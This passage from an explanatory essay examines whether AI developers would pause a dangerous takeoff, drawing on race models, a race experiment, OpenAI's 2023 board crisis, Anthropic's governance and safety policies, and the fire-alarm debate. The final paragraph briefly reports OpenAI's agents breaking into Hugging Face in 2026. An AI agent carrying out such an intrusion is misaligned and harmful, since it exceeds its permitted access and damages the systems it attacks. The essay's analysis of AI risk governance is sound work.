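| If only the leader pauses, at the best time and for as long as it can | 29% | 49% |
| Longest pause before the follower overtakes the leader | 12.0 months | 11.9 months |

The slower takeoff doesn't let the leader pause alone for longer, because Gan set the follower's catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. But the best time for the leader to pause is at the start of the 18-month takeoff and nearly 15 months into the 36-month one.

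The table is also not evidence that slow takeoffs are more dangerous, because both columns assume that the leader's own development would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If a slower takeoff gave researchers more time to find faults, as Christiano expects, that figure should be lower in the right-hand column. Since the table holds the leader's own risk constant, the extra danger must come from the follower, which spends longer developing dangerous AI and learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. After a 36-month mutual pause in the slower takeoff, the follower accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk. If an agreement required it to do as much safety research as the leader, the total would fall to 1.5%.

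Most of the important inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. They include the 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff, the follower's six-month lag and the 12 months it needs to catch up with a halted leader. Gan added other assumptions, such as that computing power doubles every six months and that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability. If the leader's risk at full speed were 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race between the two countries would be 28% instead of 80%.

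The figures in the table depend even more on the assumption that all danger ends as soon as either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month mutual pause in the 18-month takeoff leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe rather than 6.7%. The chance is 94% if only the leader pauses and 99% if both race. So the apparent success of a pause depends largely on what the winner does afterwards, which the model does not cover.

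Slowing down alone can backfire. In the 18-month takeoff, the leader could cap its own monthly risk, or make its researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. Each rule makes the leader's own development safer, but if the follower keeps racing, the world's chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the cap and to 87% under the delay. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when its rival can catch up by building AI that is equally powerful but less safe. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a milder version of the delay. This result is a reason to apply such waits to every developer, and for a company acting alone to do most of its waiting early.

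Mutual pauses also weaken with time. Both countries keep adding chips while they wait, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader in secret if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started 24 months later. With the payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, whichever takeoff they were in. The 19-month figure is only an illustration, but any pause that lets computing power grow would face the same problem.

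### What people did in a simplified race

Unlike these models, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the choices of real people. Volunteers recruited online played rival technology companies in pairs. The analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them South African.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

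A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

| Maximum risk to a winner | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected earnings over nine rounds if both always choose Unsafe | If both always choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
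| 10% | 64.0% | £1.22 | £1.18 |
| 60% | 55.8% | £0.54 | £1.18 |
| 90% | 56.4% | £0.14 | £1.18 |

The shares cover every round after the first, and the earnings follow from the rules. Across all groups, players chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

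The rules explain part of this behaviour. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Safe. In a nine-round game, the other player can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, at a 10% risk of losing everything. That is worth about £1.99 on average, compared with £1.18 for choosing Safe throughout. Players therefore had a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally, and their opponents had the same reason to respond with Unsafe.

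In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was smaller in the preregistered analysis and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. A simpler analysis pointed weakly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm it. The pattern does fit the model of two states, in which the state that is behind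 has more to gain from racing.

### From models and small stakes to real companies

The models are good for testing whether an argument follows from its assumptions. In several of them, companies that care only about profit stop without any law or contract, because a disaster would end their profits too. So the common claim that such a company will never stop while a rival might continue doesn't follow from the profit motive alone. The models can't show which case describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because that depends on the size of the prize, the danger and what each company believes about the others, and nobody has good measurements of any of these.

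Executives' public statements are weaker evidence than they seem of whether a company would stop. In the payoff example with a $50 billion prize and the lower risks, each company prefers a joint pause to a joint race but would still race if its rival paused. Amodei's preference for a joint pause therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would pause if its rivals did. Hassabis said yes to a more useful question, which supposed that everyone else would stop, but his answer doesn't bind his company. A company's behavior after a rival had actually stopped would be better evidence. Google released a model during Anthropic's delay, but Anthropic was still selling its existing models, so this was not a clear test.

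Executives may also care about more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms counted the harm to society as well as to themselves. But concern for society can also give an executive an extra reason to stay ahead, if he trusts his own company to build AI safely and distrusts its rivals. This reason is missing from the models of competing firms, in which every firm is equally safe.

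The experiment also left out the shared disaster that makes pausing stable in the models, since a setback hurt only the winner. Players could not talk to each other or make an agreement, and they could not pause, because even the Safe choice moved them forward. Someone who risks £2 against a stranger for twenty minutes may be careless in a way a company with a trillion dollars at stake would not be. The tendency to copy a rival's risky choice is probably the finding most likely to apply to AI developers, because people do the same in many other repeated games.

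All the models also treat a company as a single person with fixed goals. In a real company, the chief executive might want to stop while investors want to continue, or the board might want to stop while the chief executive doesn't. Whether the company pauses then depends partly on who can overrule whom.

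## Whether boards, committees and pledges hold against commercial pressure

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them, but within five days they agreed to take him back. This is the clearest example of what can happen when the people formally in charge of a frontier developer make a decision that its staff and backers oppose, although the directors were not trying to order a pause.

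### Five days at OpenAI

A charity controlled OpenAI, and the charity's directors chose their own successors, so investors could not elect or remove them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Two of the six directors, Altman and Greg Brockman, helped run the company. The other four voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

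On Friday 17 November the four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to change their minds. On Sunday night the directors instead named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

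On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return, and of those four only D'Angelo kept his seat.

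One reading is that the board gave way to financial pressure. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work at Microsoft. Toner and McCauley took this view in The Economist in 2024, concluding that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with making a profit.

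A competing explanation is that the directors lost because they failed to explain themselves. Toner later said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Employees heard none of this during the five days. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

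The two readings are compatible. The directors lost the staff's support by staying silent, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for the staff to leave. A board that halted a training run and published the test result that had alarmed it would start with a much better case. But its employees would still own shares that a long pause might devalue, and rivals would want to hire them.

### OpenAI's safety and security committee

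OpenAI's new board set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of its members. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led the independent committee, and the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and D'Angelo served with him. OpenAI said the members could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

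OpenAI kept the committee when it reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them. The committee belongs to the Foundation, whose board chooses the committee's members and could replace them. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings. Nearly all the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards when the new structure took effect. If the committee blocked a profitable model, its members would therefore have to defend the decision to people who also ran the business.

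The power OpenAI has described covers releases, and would not clearly let the committee stop OpenAI from pretraining a model or using one internally to build its successor. The committee also depends on the company's staff to report problems, and Toner says that she and her fellow board members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has used its power or, if it hasn't, whether it was unwilling to or never needed to.

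### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic also relies on outsiders, but they choose directors instead of reviewing models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the plan as the founders "ceding control" of the board to experts who would gain little from the company's success. This group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, now has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

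The trustees share power with several other groups. The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders | One per share |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters, through a single share |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
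| N | Mostly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a narrow set of matters |

The trustees can't stop a training run themselves. They would have to elect directors who wanted a pause, or persuade the existing ones, and those directors would have to instruct the chief executive or replace him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together. He thinks the Trust looks well suited to governing a company but not designed for AI safety.

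Mowshowitz adds that an Anthropic employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Employees with the most votes still have a reason to want a high share price, because their charities would receive more. OpenAI's employees beat their board in 2023 by threatening to resign, and Anthropic's could now help defeat their trustees in a vote.

So the structure mainly protects the founders' judgement. Public shareholders can't outvote them if they want to pause, and the trustees will struggle to stop them if they want to continue. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share, and this lasts 90 days in a row, the founders lose this protection after a further transition of 450 days. The total of 540 days is about as long as the whole takeoff in the faster of the two scenarios that Gan compared. In a takeoff in the next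 few years, the founders would probably make the final decision on whether to pause.

Directors also face pressure from companies that have no vote. Google and Amazon have no say in electing Anthropic's directors, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that they are "shareholders, suppliers and resellers" at once. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either.

### The White House accord

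The White House accord would add a committee and an auditor at companies that have no equivalent of the Trust. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and that the layers include internal controls, a committee of each company's board and an outside auditor.

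A board committee consists of a company's own directors, so its independence depends on who elects them. At Anthropic the trustees elect most of the directors. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that overruled him by stopping a model.

The accord sets no penalties, so a company would not automatically lose anything by continuing a training run that an outside auditor found unsafe. The finding could still embarrass the company or give worried directors a reason to act. Companies take financial auditors seriously because a listed company whose auditor won't sign its accounts soon has trouble with its lenders and its stock exchange.

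Gan's model suggests that even very effective audits would leave most of the danger in place. With three companies racing, raising the share of computing power each spends on safety from 5% to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1%. Anthropic says it spent 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. An auditor who required 25% of all computing power would be asking for more than four times as much.

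Those percentages depend on the model's assumed risk, but they point to a weakness in the accord itself. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but a company can follow all of them and still race.

### Pledges to stop

A written promise might help where a committee is weak, because directors could cite it when refusing to continue. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building general AI first. OpenAI suggested that this would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

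Under the clause, OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough, careful enough and sufficiently like-minded, and it has never announced that any rival met the test. It perhaps came closest to something similar during the crisis of November 2023, when Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the directors had asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge the company with Anthropic. He declined. The clause would not apply if every leading project were equally reckless, which is when a pause might be needed most.

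In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its own models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic also promised to define each level before its models reached the one below, so that it would have rules for a dangerous model before building one.

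Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without defining ASL-4 as fully as it had promised in its 2023 policy. A spokesperson called that policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests that would give warning as a model approached those thresholds. The policy still had some effect, because Anthropic did apply stricter safeguards to a model that might have helped novices build biological weapons.

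In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy with safety goals that it would publish and grade itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company stopped while the rest continued. Anthropic also argued that some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

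Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it all the more worrying, because the most safety-minded company in the industry could abandon its main promise without lying. The blog notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The author doesn't claim that the rise in value caused the decision, and the dates alone can't show that it did. Competition increased over the same period, so the dates fit Kaplan's explanation equally well.

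The blog's claim that the brake was "gone" is slightly overstated. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so it could still pause if it had one. But leads among American developers are short, so this condition may seldom be met. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, raised a different objection, telling Time he feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

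Kaplan's argument also leaves out the trust that a company can build by keeping a unilateral promise that requires sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such trust makes stopping more likely. Withdrawing the promise gives rivals a reason to expect a race. It is unclear how much rivals ever relied on Anthropic's promise, but there is now less trust on which to base any future agreement.

### The promise to stop together

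By June 2026 Anthropic wanted leading developers in several countries to be able to slow down or pause together, under the same conditions and with checks that each had done so, as it argued in its report *When AI Builds Itself*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that this would in practice require both the United States and China. Anthropic cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can check on each other. Fudan University objects that missile designs change slowly, whereas AI developers might release several generations of models while diplomats were still negotiating.

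Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. It published the report three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the report. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's proposals, published two days before the report, left the pace of development to elected governments.

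That criticism is fair only if the terms are vague. A promise to stop if others stop can be serious, and in the earlier payoff examples it is the sensible promise for a company to make. But a useful promise has to specify which companies must join, what event triggers the pause and what evidence would count as compliance. According to Fudan University's account, Anthropic offered only a general willingness to take part, so rivals had nothing definite to accept.

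The same vagueness caused trouble in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic said it was mainly concerned about future models that could fully automate AI research, as Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports. This position is coherent and matches the fear of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic gave this explanation at the launch, and a company that defines the limit afterwards can always set it just beyond its latest product.

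### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to be more exact in its prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits and penalties. Among the risks to its business, it disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its models from theft. Tech Trenches doubts almost everything else about the delay, but accepts that Anthropic postponed something because of the legal risk of misleading investors. Public ownership can therefore make a pause a little easier to believe.

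The company also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not adopt them. Such warnings may protect the directors. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once regulators have approved a company's disclosures, the company is less exposed to claims of securities fraud if disaster strikes. The same reasoning should apply to a delay caused by safety measures, because shareholders who bought after reading the warning would find it hard to argue that the company had deceived them.

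Other passages give investors reasons to expect the opposite. In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic said it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. This shows how quickly customers switch when someone offers a better model. If nobody did, they would keep using the existing ones, so a six-month pause would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its sales. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long contract, according to Dagens PS.

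Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, investors have bought shares in a plan to do what Amodei most wants the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understates both the danger and how much it would give up for safety, to look more like a normal company.

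Anthropic probably wouldn't have to abandon a pause in the first year for lack of money. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45–64 billion a year. But it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to cover those bills for two to three years before counting any sales or the money from its share offering. Its total planned spending is much larger, and it would have other costs. Still, the directors could sustain a one-year halt to training if existing models continued to sell. They would find it much harder to justify paying for so many idle chips, unless they used them to serve customers or do safety research.

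OpenAI's Sam Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with safety. Hindustan Times suggested the remark was aimed at his rival, since OpenAI had already said it was unlikely to be ready to list that year.

### What directors may put ahead of profit

Public shareholders have "zero voice" in how Anthropic operates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But they still have rights in court, so it matters what the law lets directors do.

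Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company must serve the shareholders' interests. Judges rarely question how they do so. Google's directors could defend a pause by arguing that an AI disaster would ruin the company. Their defence would be weaker if they said they were protecting humanity at the shareholders' expense. In 2010 a Delaware judge rejected a similar defence from Craigslist's controlling owners, who had cited the site's service to its community to justify a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder.

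Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this purpose could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance its purpose against shareholders' returns and the interests of the people the company affects. The law treats directors as having done this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could defend. They may therefore order a costly pause, or decide that the public benefits more if Anthropic stays ahead.

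Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have ignored this balance. In a listed company, they must together own at least $2 million of stock, or 2% of the shares if that is worth less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. People who own no shares can't sue under this law, even if the company has endangered them.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company's 2025 reorganisation, they obtained a commitment that directors of the commercial company would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The attorneys general would probably have to enforce this themselves, since few shareholders would sue over a safety decision that increased their returns.

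## Whether any alarm would be heeded

Directors who may lawfully put safety ahead of profit still have to decide when to do it. They will probably be judging an odd test result or incident while checking whether anyone else in the room looks worried. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley put people in a similar position in 1968.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university. While the students filled in a questionnaire, the experimenters blew smoke into the room through a wall vent and waited up to six minutes for someone to come out and report it.

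| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |
| One student and two actors | 10 | 10% |

The actors glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Groups of three real students were also slow to respond. Only 12% of these groups had reported the smoke after four minutes, according to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

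If three students each independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but so few reports would be almost impossible if the students had ignored one another.

Psychologists have repeated the finding in many laboratory settings, though Hodder Education's *Bystander intervention* points out that nobody in the early studies was in real danger. But the podcast Skeptoid reports that a 2019 study of public camera footage from three cities found that somebody stepped in to stop about 90% of real fights and quarrels, and that this was most likely when the most people were watching. *Bystander Effect*, which cites the same study, explains that each person may hold back more in a crowd, but that having more potential helpers usually makes up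 for it. If ten people each have a 20% chance of acting, at least one will help 89% of the time.

One person can break up a fight, but a coordinated halt needs every leading developer to stop, so having more developers doesn't help in the same way. If three developers each had a 75% chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance of all three stopping would be 42%. It is also easier to recognise a fight than to tell whether smoke means fire, and the warning signs AI developers see are more likely to be ambiguous, like smoke.

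### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky based an argument about AI on this experiment in a 2017 essay. He was answering people who planned to start work on AI safety once general AI was near, but the argument applies just as well to executives who plan to pause at that point.

Yudkowsky began with a puzzle about real fire alarms. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people who sit through smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He argues that nobody looks foolish for leaving then, because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks people who hesitate over smoke are mostly worried about how they will look, although it feels to them like uncertainty about the fire.

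Yudkowsky argued that AI progress gives people only smoke. When a program does something that seemed to require intelligence, people learn about the program, but also that the task may have been easier than it looked. The first impressive tasks that programs master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in Yudkowsky's view this taught researchers more about chess than about general AI. So somebody can always say that the latest result means little, and sometimes they will be right.

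Experts can't settle the question, because even the people about to make a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Researchers outside the leading project know even less. Yudkowsky picked both examples with hindsight, and fusion power is an example of the opposite error, since physicists have repeatedly expected it too early. One reader who worked on AI applications replied that if nobody can see a breakthrough coming, that is still weak evidence that none is close.

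Surveys suggest that expert forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same thing, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 121 years. Some of the gap may come from question order, since the second group had first given dates for a series of individual jobs.

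Yudkowsky also looked at why prominent researchers thought general AI was far off. They didn't know how to build it with current tools, their own work still felt difficult, and AI systems still seemed stupid to them. He expected all of this to remain true until general AI was built. Companies pay frontier engineers to do difficult things, for example, so the work will always feel difficult. But he wrongly assumed that an AI that seemed clever in conversation would already be general AI. ChatGPT seemed clever to many people in 2022, when it was still far from able to do most jobs.

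He concluded that people would not all agree it was time to act until a working general AI existed. He also did not expect institutions to improve as the danger approached. He suggested that a government that ignores news of aliens landing in thirty years will not start behaving sensibly when told they may land in five.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts who led that survey, answered him in *Beyond fire alarms*. She objects that people rarely have a fire alarm for any danger, including fires, and often act anyway. She takes no position on whether AI will have one.

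Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings, and a person sitting with actors still stays in the room. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do, then leave promptly when a person in a vest gives the order. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers had reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals first, though she isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation.

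She thinks alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, give nervous people something objective to point to, signal that somebody in authority wants the building empty, and make an unbearable noise. Creating common knowledge may also play a part, but she doubts that it is the main reason alarms work.

Grace also questions whether the students in the smoke were embarrassed. They told Latané and Darley afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They could have been hiding their embarrassment, even from themselves. But Latané and Darley had found a similar effect when nobody could see how anyone reacted. In that experiment, which Macmillan also describes, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended,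 85% of those who believed they were the only listener tried to help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The second group had little reason to fear looking foolish, but each student could assume that somebody else would act. Groups may also sometimes be right to stay calm, because seeing two other people relaxed is some evidence that there is no danger.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If executives are embarrassed, respected people can help by speaking first. If each executive assumes that a regulator or a rival will deal with the problem, someone has to be made responsible for stopping. Grace suggests a kind of fire warden inside a company, with authority to tell people to stop a project.

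She thinks groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Whoever leaves first makes it easier for the next person to follow. Suppose five AI developers are all somewhat alarmed. Company A will pause on its own judgement, B will pause once one other company has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. All five then pause, one after another. If B instead waits for two others, only A pauses. A small change in one company's attitude can therefore decide whether all five pause or only one does, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

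Grace admits that this process may not be good enough, and in a footnote she suspects that people will coordinate to act on AI too late. One reader of her essay added that if alarms exist only where people have built them, the lack of one for AI is more worrying. Grace concludes from the same fact that people should build some. She recommends writing the rules calmly, well before an emergency, when nobody looks frightened for being cautious.

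The events of 2023 help show how much embarrassment matters. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* says that some people saw ChatGPT's release as something like a fire alarm, because it made the public more aware of AI and was followed by much more attention to safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, an executive could hardly look foolish for taking the danger seriously, but none of the three companies paused.

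So Yudkowsky was right, at least then, that no alarm would stop the companies, but probably not for the reason he gave. The companies carried on even after concern had become respectable. Fear of losing ground to rivals explains this better than fear of ridicule, although some of those who signed may also have thought the danger was still several years away.

### Milestones that people once named as signals

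People have often suggested that a particular achievement would show that general AI is close. In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who doubts that AI threatens humanity, proposed several "canaries", named after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, they included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni expected that once one of these appeared, there would be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. He thought that passing the full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning.

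One of his limited tests used Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", people know at once that "it" means the trophy. According to a comment on the forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the best score from 63% to 71% in 2019, while people scored about 92%. By the end of that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, which Etzioni ran, had reported a score of 90%, so programs had almost matched people on this test when he named it as a canary. The same researchers had also written a harder set of problems, because they suspected that programs were exploiting quirks in the old ones. Yudkowsky expected people to raise this kind of doubt, and it was reasonable.

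OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a short form of the Turing test in 2025. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had participants talk with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By Etzioni's standard, it was then too late for a warning, but developers went on as before. Many researchers had long since decided that the test mostly measures imitation.

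In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, to earn a gold medal. AISafety.info uses this as its example of an event that could be a fire alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. Christiano and Yudkowsky had come close to such an agreement. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and Christiano said that a gold medal would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. But they had not agreed on what anyone should do if it happened, and no developer stopped.

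These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that no milestone produces agreement, but they are weaker evidence that people were wrong to carry on. Anyone who had halted AI research after Deep Blue would have acted decades too early, and the sceptics who said that chess was a special case were right. A good signal should rarely appear before the danger is close and usually appear once it is. Famous games and tests tend to fail this standard because people choose them for being impressive. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a more careful method, in which experts jointly map how advances depend on one another and then choose early warning signs from the map.

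Yudkowsky's prediction that opinion would hardly move until near the end has held up less well. By 2026 the chief executive of a leading developer was publicly asking the industry to slow down, which few would have expected in 2017. No single milestone caused this shift, which looks much more like the gradual escalation Grace describes.

### Whether an accident would do more than a milestone

A warning shot, unlike a milestone, does damage or shows an AI misbehaving, so people can't dismiss it just by saying the task was easy. Some supporters of a slowdown expect that one bad incident could achieve what years of argument haven't. They point to nuclear power, where accidents have often changed policy by more than the number of deaths would suggest. Within days of the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, which killed nobody in Germany, the German government ordered its oldest reactors to shut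 down, and it later closed all the rest.

Even these supporters say that people would have to blame the AI itself. If people blame terrorists, China or a careless operator, the government may decide that it needs better AI of its own, which would speed up development. The supporters also say that campaigners need to have made their case before the incident, because the explanation people accept in the first days and weeks matters a great deal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, investigators could show that AI agents had carried out the attack, but the cause may be harder to prove next time.

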